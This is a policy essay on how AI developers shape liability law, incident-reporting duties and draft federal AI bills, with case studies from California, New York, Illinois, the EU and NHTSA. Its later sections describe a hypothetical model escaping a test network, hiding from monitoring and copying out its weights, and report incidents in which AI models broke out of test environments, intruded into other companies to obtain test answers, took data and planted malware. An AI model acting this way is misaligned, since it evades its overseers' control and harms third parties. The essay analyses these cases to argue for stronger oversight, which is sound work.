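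Later revision works well when an authority can withdraw its approval, as the FAA did. The 2026 framework is much weaker here because officials can rewrite it and tell only the participating companies. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Several federal bills would create powers to suspend a model. De Mooy would add a time limit, after which the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. That would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would also bring back something like the automatic approval that Kelsey had to work around in 1960.

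## Is liability harder to shape because courts apply it?

Companies probably find courts harder to influence than regulators. A licensing authority gives them a single office to lobby, while liability spreads similar decisions across hundreds of courts, and anyone harmed can sue without an official's consent. Dickinson's argument for leaving new technology to the general law depends on this difference. But a legislature can take a question away from the courts, and at least one AI developer has testified for a bill that would have done so.

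### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The American judge Learned Hand reduced carelessness to a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent, or

B < P × L,

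where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose the company in the opening example could have spent $2 million on safeguards that cut the chance of the water utility's $40 million loss from 10% to 2%. The safeguards would have prevented $3.2 million in expected losses, so it was careless to leave them out. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but this is roughly what they weigh.

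The utility could still lose its case, because many American courts don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Its case would be stronger if the intruder had physically damaged the pumps.

In product liability cases, courts judge the product rather than the company's conduct. Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In design cases, though, American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. They have also disagreed about whether software is a product. Families suing over chatbots often make design claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, for example, reports a suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

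### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible on appeal. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

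This rule matters for AI because so few companies set the common practice. If all the leading developers skip a test, a court can still find that a careful developer would have run it. By contrast, a developer can pass the Illinois audit by following a weak framework it wrote itself.

The rule has exceptions. American courts have usually judged doctors by the customs of their own profession. If judges come to see frontier AI as similarly specialised, the practices of the largest developers could become the legal standard.

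Courts can also get evidence that outside evaluators can't. METR sees what a developer agrees to show it, whereas a claimant can ask a court to order the release of internal documents and can question employees under oath. Each side's lawyers then challenge the other side's experts.

Companies can influence judges, particularly in the many American states that elect them. After a jury ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million, its chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect a new justice to West Virginia's highest court. The justice then voted to overturn the verdict. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that he should have stood aside. But a company would have to influence courts in many states, and it cannot easily predict which court will hear the next case.

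### Choosing which cases to fight

Companies can influence case law even if every judge is fair. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", which go to court often, from "one-shotters", who may do so once in their lives. A repeat player can settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable precedent. Over time, the published rulings come to favour it.

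Suppose 200 families bring similar claims against a developer, each worth $5 million and with a 20% chance of success. An appeal in the first case has a 40% chance of producing a ruling that raises the other claims' chances to 50%. That ruling would cost the developer about $300 million (199 × $5 million × 0.3), so avoiding the appeal is worth about $120 million. The developer can afford to offer the first family far more than $5 million, and the family will probably accept because it has only one case.

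The best-known chatbot case ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google and the company's two founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review that ruling, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

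Social media companies have done much the same. YouTube settled before the second Los Angeles test trial over harm to children (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap's settlements then ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). This fits Galanter's account, but companies also settle to avoid publicity or a large award, and the families may have received good offers.

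An AI company has more difficulty settling every case when many plaintiffs sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that five private plaintiffs brought complaints the same week. *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a suit in which a family alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Plaintiffs' lawyers can also be repeat players, as the companies are. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, and a law firm with many such clients has its own interest in setting a favorable precedent.

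Contract terms offer companies another defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT, citing terms of use under which users under 18 needed parental consent and all users relied on the service at their own risk. Terms like these can limit claims by people who accept them, but the water utility had not accepted any.

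### California before and after August 2024

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have combined liability with penalties that the state could seek before any harm occurred. Its early versions required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, and let the state sue for large penalties if a developer fell short.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee by letter that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should let developers choose their own and hold them responsible for actual catastrophes. The committee endorsed an amended bill about three weeks later.

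| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Bill as passed in August |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against failure to publish or follow a safety protocol, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risks | Developers face penalties for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat, but courts may order changes earlier |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Included, with a comparison to other developers' protocols |
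| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove the catch-all category of other grave harms | Kept |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, credits Anthropic's recommendations for several of the changes and notes that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". It also wrongly reports that the attorney general could seek a court order only after a catastrophe. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has no such limit, and Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) confirms that courts could act before harm occurred.

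The evidence of influence is strong because the requests were specific, the changes came quickly, and several closely matched what was requested. Anthropic (2024) told the governor on 21 August that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs. But others were also asking for changes. WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, a reposted news report, describes the concessions as an attempt to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google, which opposed the bill. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, a member of Congress objected that the bill based liability on technical guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection further work on enforcement.

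In one respect, the legislature weakened the bill more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state enforce the duty to publish a protocol even if no harm had occurred. Under the final text, a developer that published no protocol could face a court order, but no civil penalty unless harm or an imminent threat followed.

Whether the public lost depends on how good the state's early guidance would have been, since penalties for breaking bad rules would not have made anyone safer. But the final bill still had a serious penalty for a first violation, up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute, or up to $13.9 million for a $139 million run. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that only the attorney general can seek them.

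The comparison with other developers' protocols could have helped incumbents, since each would have been judged partly against the others. But the bill made this factor "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found all the developers careless, as Hand did with the tugs.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed two liability laws on the same day in September 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over carelessness. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

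The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, blamed industry lobbying. Technology companies had opposed the directive, but several governments also doubted that it was needed, and the Commission had just promised to reduce regulation. The US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European technology rules in Paris on the day the Commission adopted the plan that included the withdrawal. Industry probably contributed to the withdrawal, but there is no amended clause to compare with what companies requested.

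The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't exclude their liability by contract, and countries can no longer cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products, as the old directive allowed.

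The surviving directive therefore contains much of what the withdrawn one offered, but only for individuals who suffer death, injury, property damage or loss of data. As a company, the water utility could not use it. A job applicant rejected by a biased system could not use it either, though the withdrawn directive might have helped. The new law also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. For frontier models, the companies being sued hold much of that knowledge.

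### A shield for the worst accidents

A safe harbour may reward useful work. Texas's AI law of 2025 gives a company a defence against the attorney general if it finds a violation through its own testing. California's SB 813 would have offered protection in return for outside certification. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, proposed much weaker conditions for protection.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, either through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer could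 still have been liable for carelessly causing a smaller harm.

The bill set almost no standard for the protocol, which needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing. The developer could redact it to protect trade secrets. The developer did not have to publish it at all if it expected the new model to be materially no different from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

OpenAI testified for the bill, which its sponsor called "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability for catastrophes. In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". It said it had backed the bill to encourage consistent national standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

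That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which required developers to publish only if they wanted the shield. Without the shield, there would have been almost nothing left to support. However, OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, the stronger Illinois bill that became law. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It is therefore an example of attempted influence rather than capture.

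Another form of liability seems to have disappeared in Illinois. Fortune reported that SB 3261, an earlier version of SB 315 that Anthropic supported, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the final law as focused on the most severe harms from frontier models, with no right for private individuals to sue. It is unclear who wanted the change. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would strengthen liability by allowing product liability claims against AI developers for defective design.

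### Harm that nobody can pay for

Proving causation may be the biggest obstacle for claimants. Suppose an intruder would have a 60% chance of stopping the pumps without the model and a 90% chance with it. The model then accounts for a third of successful attacks (30 ÷ 90). A court usually asks whether the harm would more likely than not have happened without the model. In this example it would have, so the developer pays nothing, even though its model made a successful attack 50% more likely.

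A company also can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it bears at most 5% of the loss and has too little financial reason to prevent the other 95%. Smaller companies reach this limit with much less damage. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants to compete with its other creditors.

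Compulsory insurance is one response. An insurer that might have to pay has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 took a similar approach to American nuclear power, but it also capped liability at $560 million per accident, after reactor manufacturers warned that they would not build without protection. AI developers could win a similar cap in exchange for accepting compulsory insurance. Insurers also have limited funds and little data on AI catastrophes, and some have sought to exclude AI claims from their policies.

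The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss, to make developers pay in advance for disasters they could never afford. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1% chance of a $40 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could not pay $950 billion of the larger loss, which is $9.5 million when multiplied by its probability. To make the developer bear that risk, a court would add

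$9.5 million ÷ 0.01 = $950 million

to the damages whenever the smaller accident happened. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe before it occurred.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is hard to estimate. If the true figure is ten times smaller, the award should be $95 million, and the developer will have the best-paid experts arguing for the smaller figure. American law would probably have to change too. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that such damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Here the punitive damages would be almost 24 times as large.

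### Strong in court, weaker in the legislature

Companies have difficulty influencing how liability is defined. "Reasonable care" is vague, but judges decide what it means, and under *The T.J. Hooper* an industry can't settle the question by agreeing on low standards. Persuading one legislature to raise a compute threshold would be much easier for a company than persuading courts across the country that it need not be careful.

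Measurement is strong in cases that go to trial, because both sides can test the evidence and the court can order a company to hand over evidence it would rather keep private. But most claims end before trial, and confidential settlements can keep that evidence from the public. Europe's new presumptions should help individuals who cannot inspect a model themselves.

Liability is most vulnerable to shaping through exemptions. One clause in a statute can remove a whole class of claims, as SB 3444 would have done, and contract terms can limit others without legislation.

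Courts revise the law slowly, one case at a time, and companies with many cases can affect which questions reach an appeal. But no company can stop a new claimant from raising a question again unless a statute blocks the claim, such as a federal law that preempts state law. Legislators could protect liability as a trigger by voiding waivers of it, as SB 1047 would have done, and by refusing to give a developer immunity in exchange for documents it writes itself.

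## Can firms decide what counts as a reportable incident?

People can't sue over an event they don't know about, and officials can't investigate it. A reporting duty therefore requires the developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. But the developer is often the only party that knows about the event, and it usually makes the first decision about whether the law covers it.

### The parts of a reporting duty

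If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, the developer's duty to report it depends on which events the law lists and how severe they must be. Some laws count a theft only if it leads to an injury. The law must also specify how much the developer has to know before the deadline starts to run, how long it then has to report, who receives the report, and how much of it the public may see.

The knowledge requirement can matter more than the deadline. If an engineer sees convincing signs of the theft on day 2 and investigators confirm it on day 40, a developer with 72 hours from forming a reasonable belief must report by day 5, while one with 15 days from confirmation can wait until day 55. Waiting for proof accounts for 38 of the 50 extra days, and the longer deadline accounts for the other 12. The developer also runs the investigation, so it can influence when the proof arrives.

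Developers have the least room for judgement when the duty to report depends on an event that other people can observe. A death, for example, is recorded in a death certificate and often a police file. A theft of model weights is also a matter of fact, though outsiders may not learn of it. Developers have more room when the duty depends on whether an event shows an increased risk of catastrophe, because they have to rely on their own opinion of the model. A company that believes its model is harmless can honestly conclude that nothing the model did increased the risk.

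Waiting for a death has an obvious cost, though. The authority gets few false alarms, but it also gets no warning.

### How California's definition shrank

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines these in most respects more narrowly than the earlier definition in a July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

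| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft | Any | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this | Any | Only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
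| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Only the last change made the definition broader. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the restriction of some categories to actual harm among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The bill's named opponents were business groups, so they very probably influenced this restriction. The analysis doesn't show which of them asked for it, or whether any AI developer did. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions, according to the analysis, because the amendments had gone into print only the week before.

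Legislators could have excluded minor lapses from the July wording without also excluding a theft by a foreign government. The concern about minor lapses was fair, since an employee who opened the wrong folder might have had "unauthorised access" to the weights, and an office that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. But under the enacted law, a developer does not have to report even a foreign government's theft of the weights until a person has been hurt and someone has connected the injury to the stolen model.

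The law's emergency rule has the same gap. A developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most kinds count only after someone has been hurt. If terrorists stole a model but had not yet used it, the theft would not qualify.

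### New York's bargain

New York's legislature passed a much broader definition in June 2025, in a bill that the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). A "safety incident" could be the theft or escape of a model's weights, the critical failure of a control, unauthorised use, or a model acting without a user's request. An event could count even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the developer's judgement still mattered.

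Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her proposal gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only when one had definitely happened. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). But they gave up their definition of an incident, and the bill that rewrote the law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's four categories almost word for word.

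A short reporting deadline does little if hardly any event triggers it. The sponsors' side presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* correctly lists it among the protections that go beyond California's. But in the stolen-weights example, the June bill would probably have required a report by day 5, while the final law requires none unless the theft leads to a death or an injury.

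MultiState attributes the rewriting to the governor, who may have wanted New York to match California. But opponents had already persuaded California to narrow its definition, so New York adopted the result of that lobbying whether or not anyone asked for it in Albany. Illinois did the same in its General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (19 May 2026), which has the same four categories. Developers there must report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027.

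All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California's first is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to omit nearly every interesting detail to avoid identifying one.

### Europe's list of harms

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) must report serious incidents. Both articles rely on the same definition, which covers deaths, serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The company in the opening example could argue that the disruption was not irreversible, since the water utility's pumps restarted after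 two days.

The harm may be indirect. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, so a slow investigation can't delay the report indefinitely. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Parliament had wanted a 72-hour limit for serious incidents generally, but the drafts alone don't show who resisted it.

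Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, and these mostly match those in Article 73. The Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

### An escape that harms nobody

Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking skills on a closed network. The model finds an unknown flaw in the surrounding software, reaches the internet and reads a few public websites before the test ends. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer notices the escape in the logs four days later. The table shows whether the developer would have to report this, and how the answer changes if the model also hid from monitoring or copied its weights out.

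| Rule | Escape only | Model also hides from monitoring | Model also copies out its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 draft | No | Yes, in 15 days | Yes, in 15 days |
| California, as enacted | No | Only if it shows much greater catastrophic risk; 15 days | Only if someone dies or is injured; 15 days |
| New York and Illinois laws | No | As in California, but 72 hours | As in California, but 72 hours |
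| New York, June 2025 bill | If it shows greater risk of critical harm; 72 hours | Same | Same |
| EU Act and Code | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, in five days |

Even in the middle column, the developer has another defence, because the state laws exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably shouldn't apply to this test, which was a hacking test, but the developer designed it and can describe its purpose. The FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this argument by counting a loss of control as an incident even if it hurts nobody.

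An escape like this is still worth knowing about, because the same flaw could let a model with a more harmful task escape. A regulator that fears too many trivial reports could ask for a brief monthly list of minor incidents and keep the urgent deadline for serious ones. American road-safety officials have done something similar with robotaxis.

### Crashes that carmakers must report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving. It covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a person has to supervise, and fully automated ones such as Waymo's. At first, companies had one day to report a crash if someone died or needed hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing. Robotaxi companies reported minor crashes monthly.

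The duty to report depends very little on how dangerous the company thinks its system is. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting because its software switched off at the last moment. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 Tesla crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles and found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives any notice of a crash, even a customer's complaint or a news story.

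Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 driver-assistance crashes that companies reported, or 70%. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Tesla's executives considered the published figures misleading and wanted the reporting requirement dropped. Their complaint was reasonable, because Tesla's cars send data to the company after a crash, while some competitors may hear about one only if a customer tells them. NHTSA warned that companies' access to crash data varied and that the figures were not adjusted for how far each company's cars had driven.

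Reuters had also seen a document in which President Trump's transition team recommended abolishing the requirement. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, but Reuters could not establish whether Musk had any part in the recommendation.

NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. Towing alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable, although it still does for a robotaxi crash. Minor robotaxi crashes are reportable only if the damage exceeds $1,000.

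The towing change favoured Tesla over Waymo and went in the direction Tesla wanted. Tesla objected, its chief executive's political allies made a proposal, and a partial concession followed. Tesla plausibly caused the concession, but the record doesn't establish this. The trade group for most other large carmakers had also called the order burdensome, and Tesla did not get the repeal it preferred.

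The amendment was bound to reduce the number of driver-assistance reports even if the roads became no safer. If 20 of every 100 earlier reports were required only because a vehicle was towed, the count would fall by 20% with no change in crashes. A fair comparison has to exclude those crashes from the earlier years. The lost reports may also have been useful. By late 2024 NHTSA had received more than 2,700 reports in total, and it credited them with informing ten investigations and nine recalls.

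### When the victim reports first

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. One of the models was already public and another was still in testing. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it noticed too.

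Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three earlier intrusions that nobody had noticed at the time. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and Anthropic's models had used that access to get into the systems of three other companies. The models took data in one intrusion and left malware in another.

Freedman and Hadfield, who both want outside bodies to verify developers' safety, argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's case supports this argument well, but OpenAI's supports it less because Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident. Still, a victim can often see only that someone broke in, and may need the developer to explain which model did it and how.

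SB 53 was in force throughout, but it probably didn't require either developer to report any of these intrusions. Nobody was killed or injured, and both developers could have argued that the episodes showed no materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both had also signed the EU's Code, whose five-day rule on cybersecurity breaches might have applied. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether either developer filed one.

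### Finding the missing reports

A developer can fail to report an incident because it never looked for one, decided the law didn't apply, or preferred to keep quiet. It can also file on time but leave out the most serious facts. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

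Employees can reveal such omissions if the law protects them. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices strange network traffic may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The July draft also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection in the same round of concessions to opponents. That was a substantial loss, given that a contractor's mistake led to Anthropic's three break-ins. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but MultiState notes that the final law has no whistleblower protection.

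Victims and other members of the public can report incidents in all three states. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. This is unfortunate, because comparing the two sets of reports helps to estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, the public reports 15, and five appear on both lists. The public has then reported a quarter of the developers' incidents. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60 (15 ÷ ¼), although the two lists together contain only 30. The total could well be higher, since both groups tend to notice the most conspicuous cases.

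An auditor could also read the developer's logs. If ten of a company's 10,000 test runs include an escape, an auditor who checks a random 5% of the runs has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Checking 20% raises the chance to 89%, provided the auditor recognises an escape in the logs. Such audits would also help with the problem Tesla raised, that a duty to report only known incidents favours companies that collect little data. Legislators would first have to require developers to keep adequate logs.

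Somebody also needs the power to investigate reported incidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* finds that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents, whereas transport regulators pair reporting with boards that investigate root causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can demand documents and testimony after a plane crash. SB 53 gives the emergency office that receives its reports no new power to do this. An investigative board also needs a secure legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, had no statute of its own and could not compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining a breach of American telephone networks.

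### What firms can still control

The definition of a reportable incident is the weakest point of the state reporting laws. Opponents of one bill got the definition narrowed in a few weeks, and two other states adopted the narrower version. A plain list of events, such as any theft of model weights or any escape of a model onto the internet, would give developers less to argue about. Officials, rather than developers, would decide which cases were trivial.

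Firms find it hard to influence how an incident is measured when an outsider sees it, as with a car crash or the intrusion at Hugging Face. Influence is easier when the incident happens inside a developer's own systems, unless an auditor or investigator can read the logs.

Reporting costs little, so small developers need an exemption less than they would under a licensing or audit requirement. California still gave them a partial one. Every frontier developer there must report, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a developer below the revenue threshold faces no stated fine for failing to report. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, without sending the state a copy of their reports. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), requires developers to send a copy.

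Each year, California must review who counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, but it need not review what counts as an incident. Officials in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their states' laws, but the legislatures don't have to adopt them. NHTSA has far more freedom. It created its crash-reporting order, and narrowed it four years later, without waiting for Congress.

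## What changes when a developer drafts the whole law?

Companies usually lobby over one clause at a time, as Google and Microsoft did when they sought to remove discrimination from the EU Code's compulsory list. A company that writes a whole bill can be strict in one place and lenient in another, and it can leave out a safeguard without anyone having to delete it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill can be compared with the FRONTIER Act, which House members had introduced on the same subject three months earlier.

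### Where the House bill came from

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

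Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill. They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, gave the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a model, and limited preemption to three subjects. They also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, and the new preemption clause has no end date.

Outsiders influenced this bill too. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill's system of independent verification organisations comes from Fathom, a non-profit, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom's staff. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had proposed something similar with the law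 professor Gillian Hadfield in 2019, when he worked at OpenAI. Fathom has an interest in seeing its idea adopted, but it would have no duties under the bill, whereas Anthropic would owe most of the duties in its own draft.

### The two texts side by side

Anthropic's draft is unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and penalties left blank or in brackets. The draft has no sponsor and never mentions Anthropic. But *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in Anthropic's public Advanced AI Framework.

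| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Firms covered | Three tiers, based on revenue and spending | Two tiers, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Evaluators | Need a licence to assess the largest firms; report at least every six months | Register without a licence; evaluate every 180 days |
| Incidents | Any theft of weights or loss of control, among others; 72 hours | Dangerous incidents; within days |
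| Power to suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request, initially for 45 days |
| State laws displaced | Safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | The same three subjects, plus suspension of a model over catastrophic risk |
| Later revision | Officials set and update standards, but can only raise the coverage thresholds | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

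The bill's definition of an incident undoes much of what opponents won in California in 2025. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one had been hurt. But the bill gives officials no general power to demand documents or testimony about an incident, so they would depend heavily on what the developer chose to tell them.

### The stricter number

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the bill's, and both texts count later training as well as the original run. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, compared with $139 million for 10²⁶. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover start-ups and raise their costs. Some start-ups can afford a $14 million run. Most of them would fall below the revenue test and avoid the heavier duties, but they would still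 need a lawyer to confirm that.

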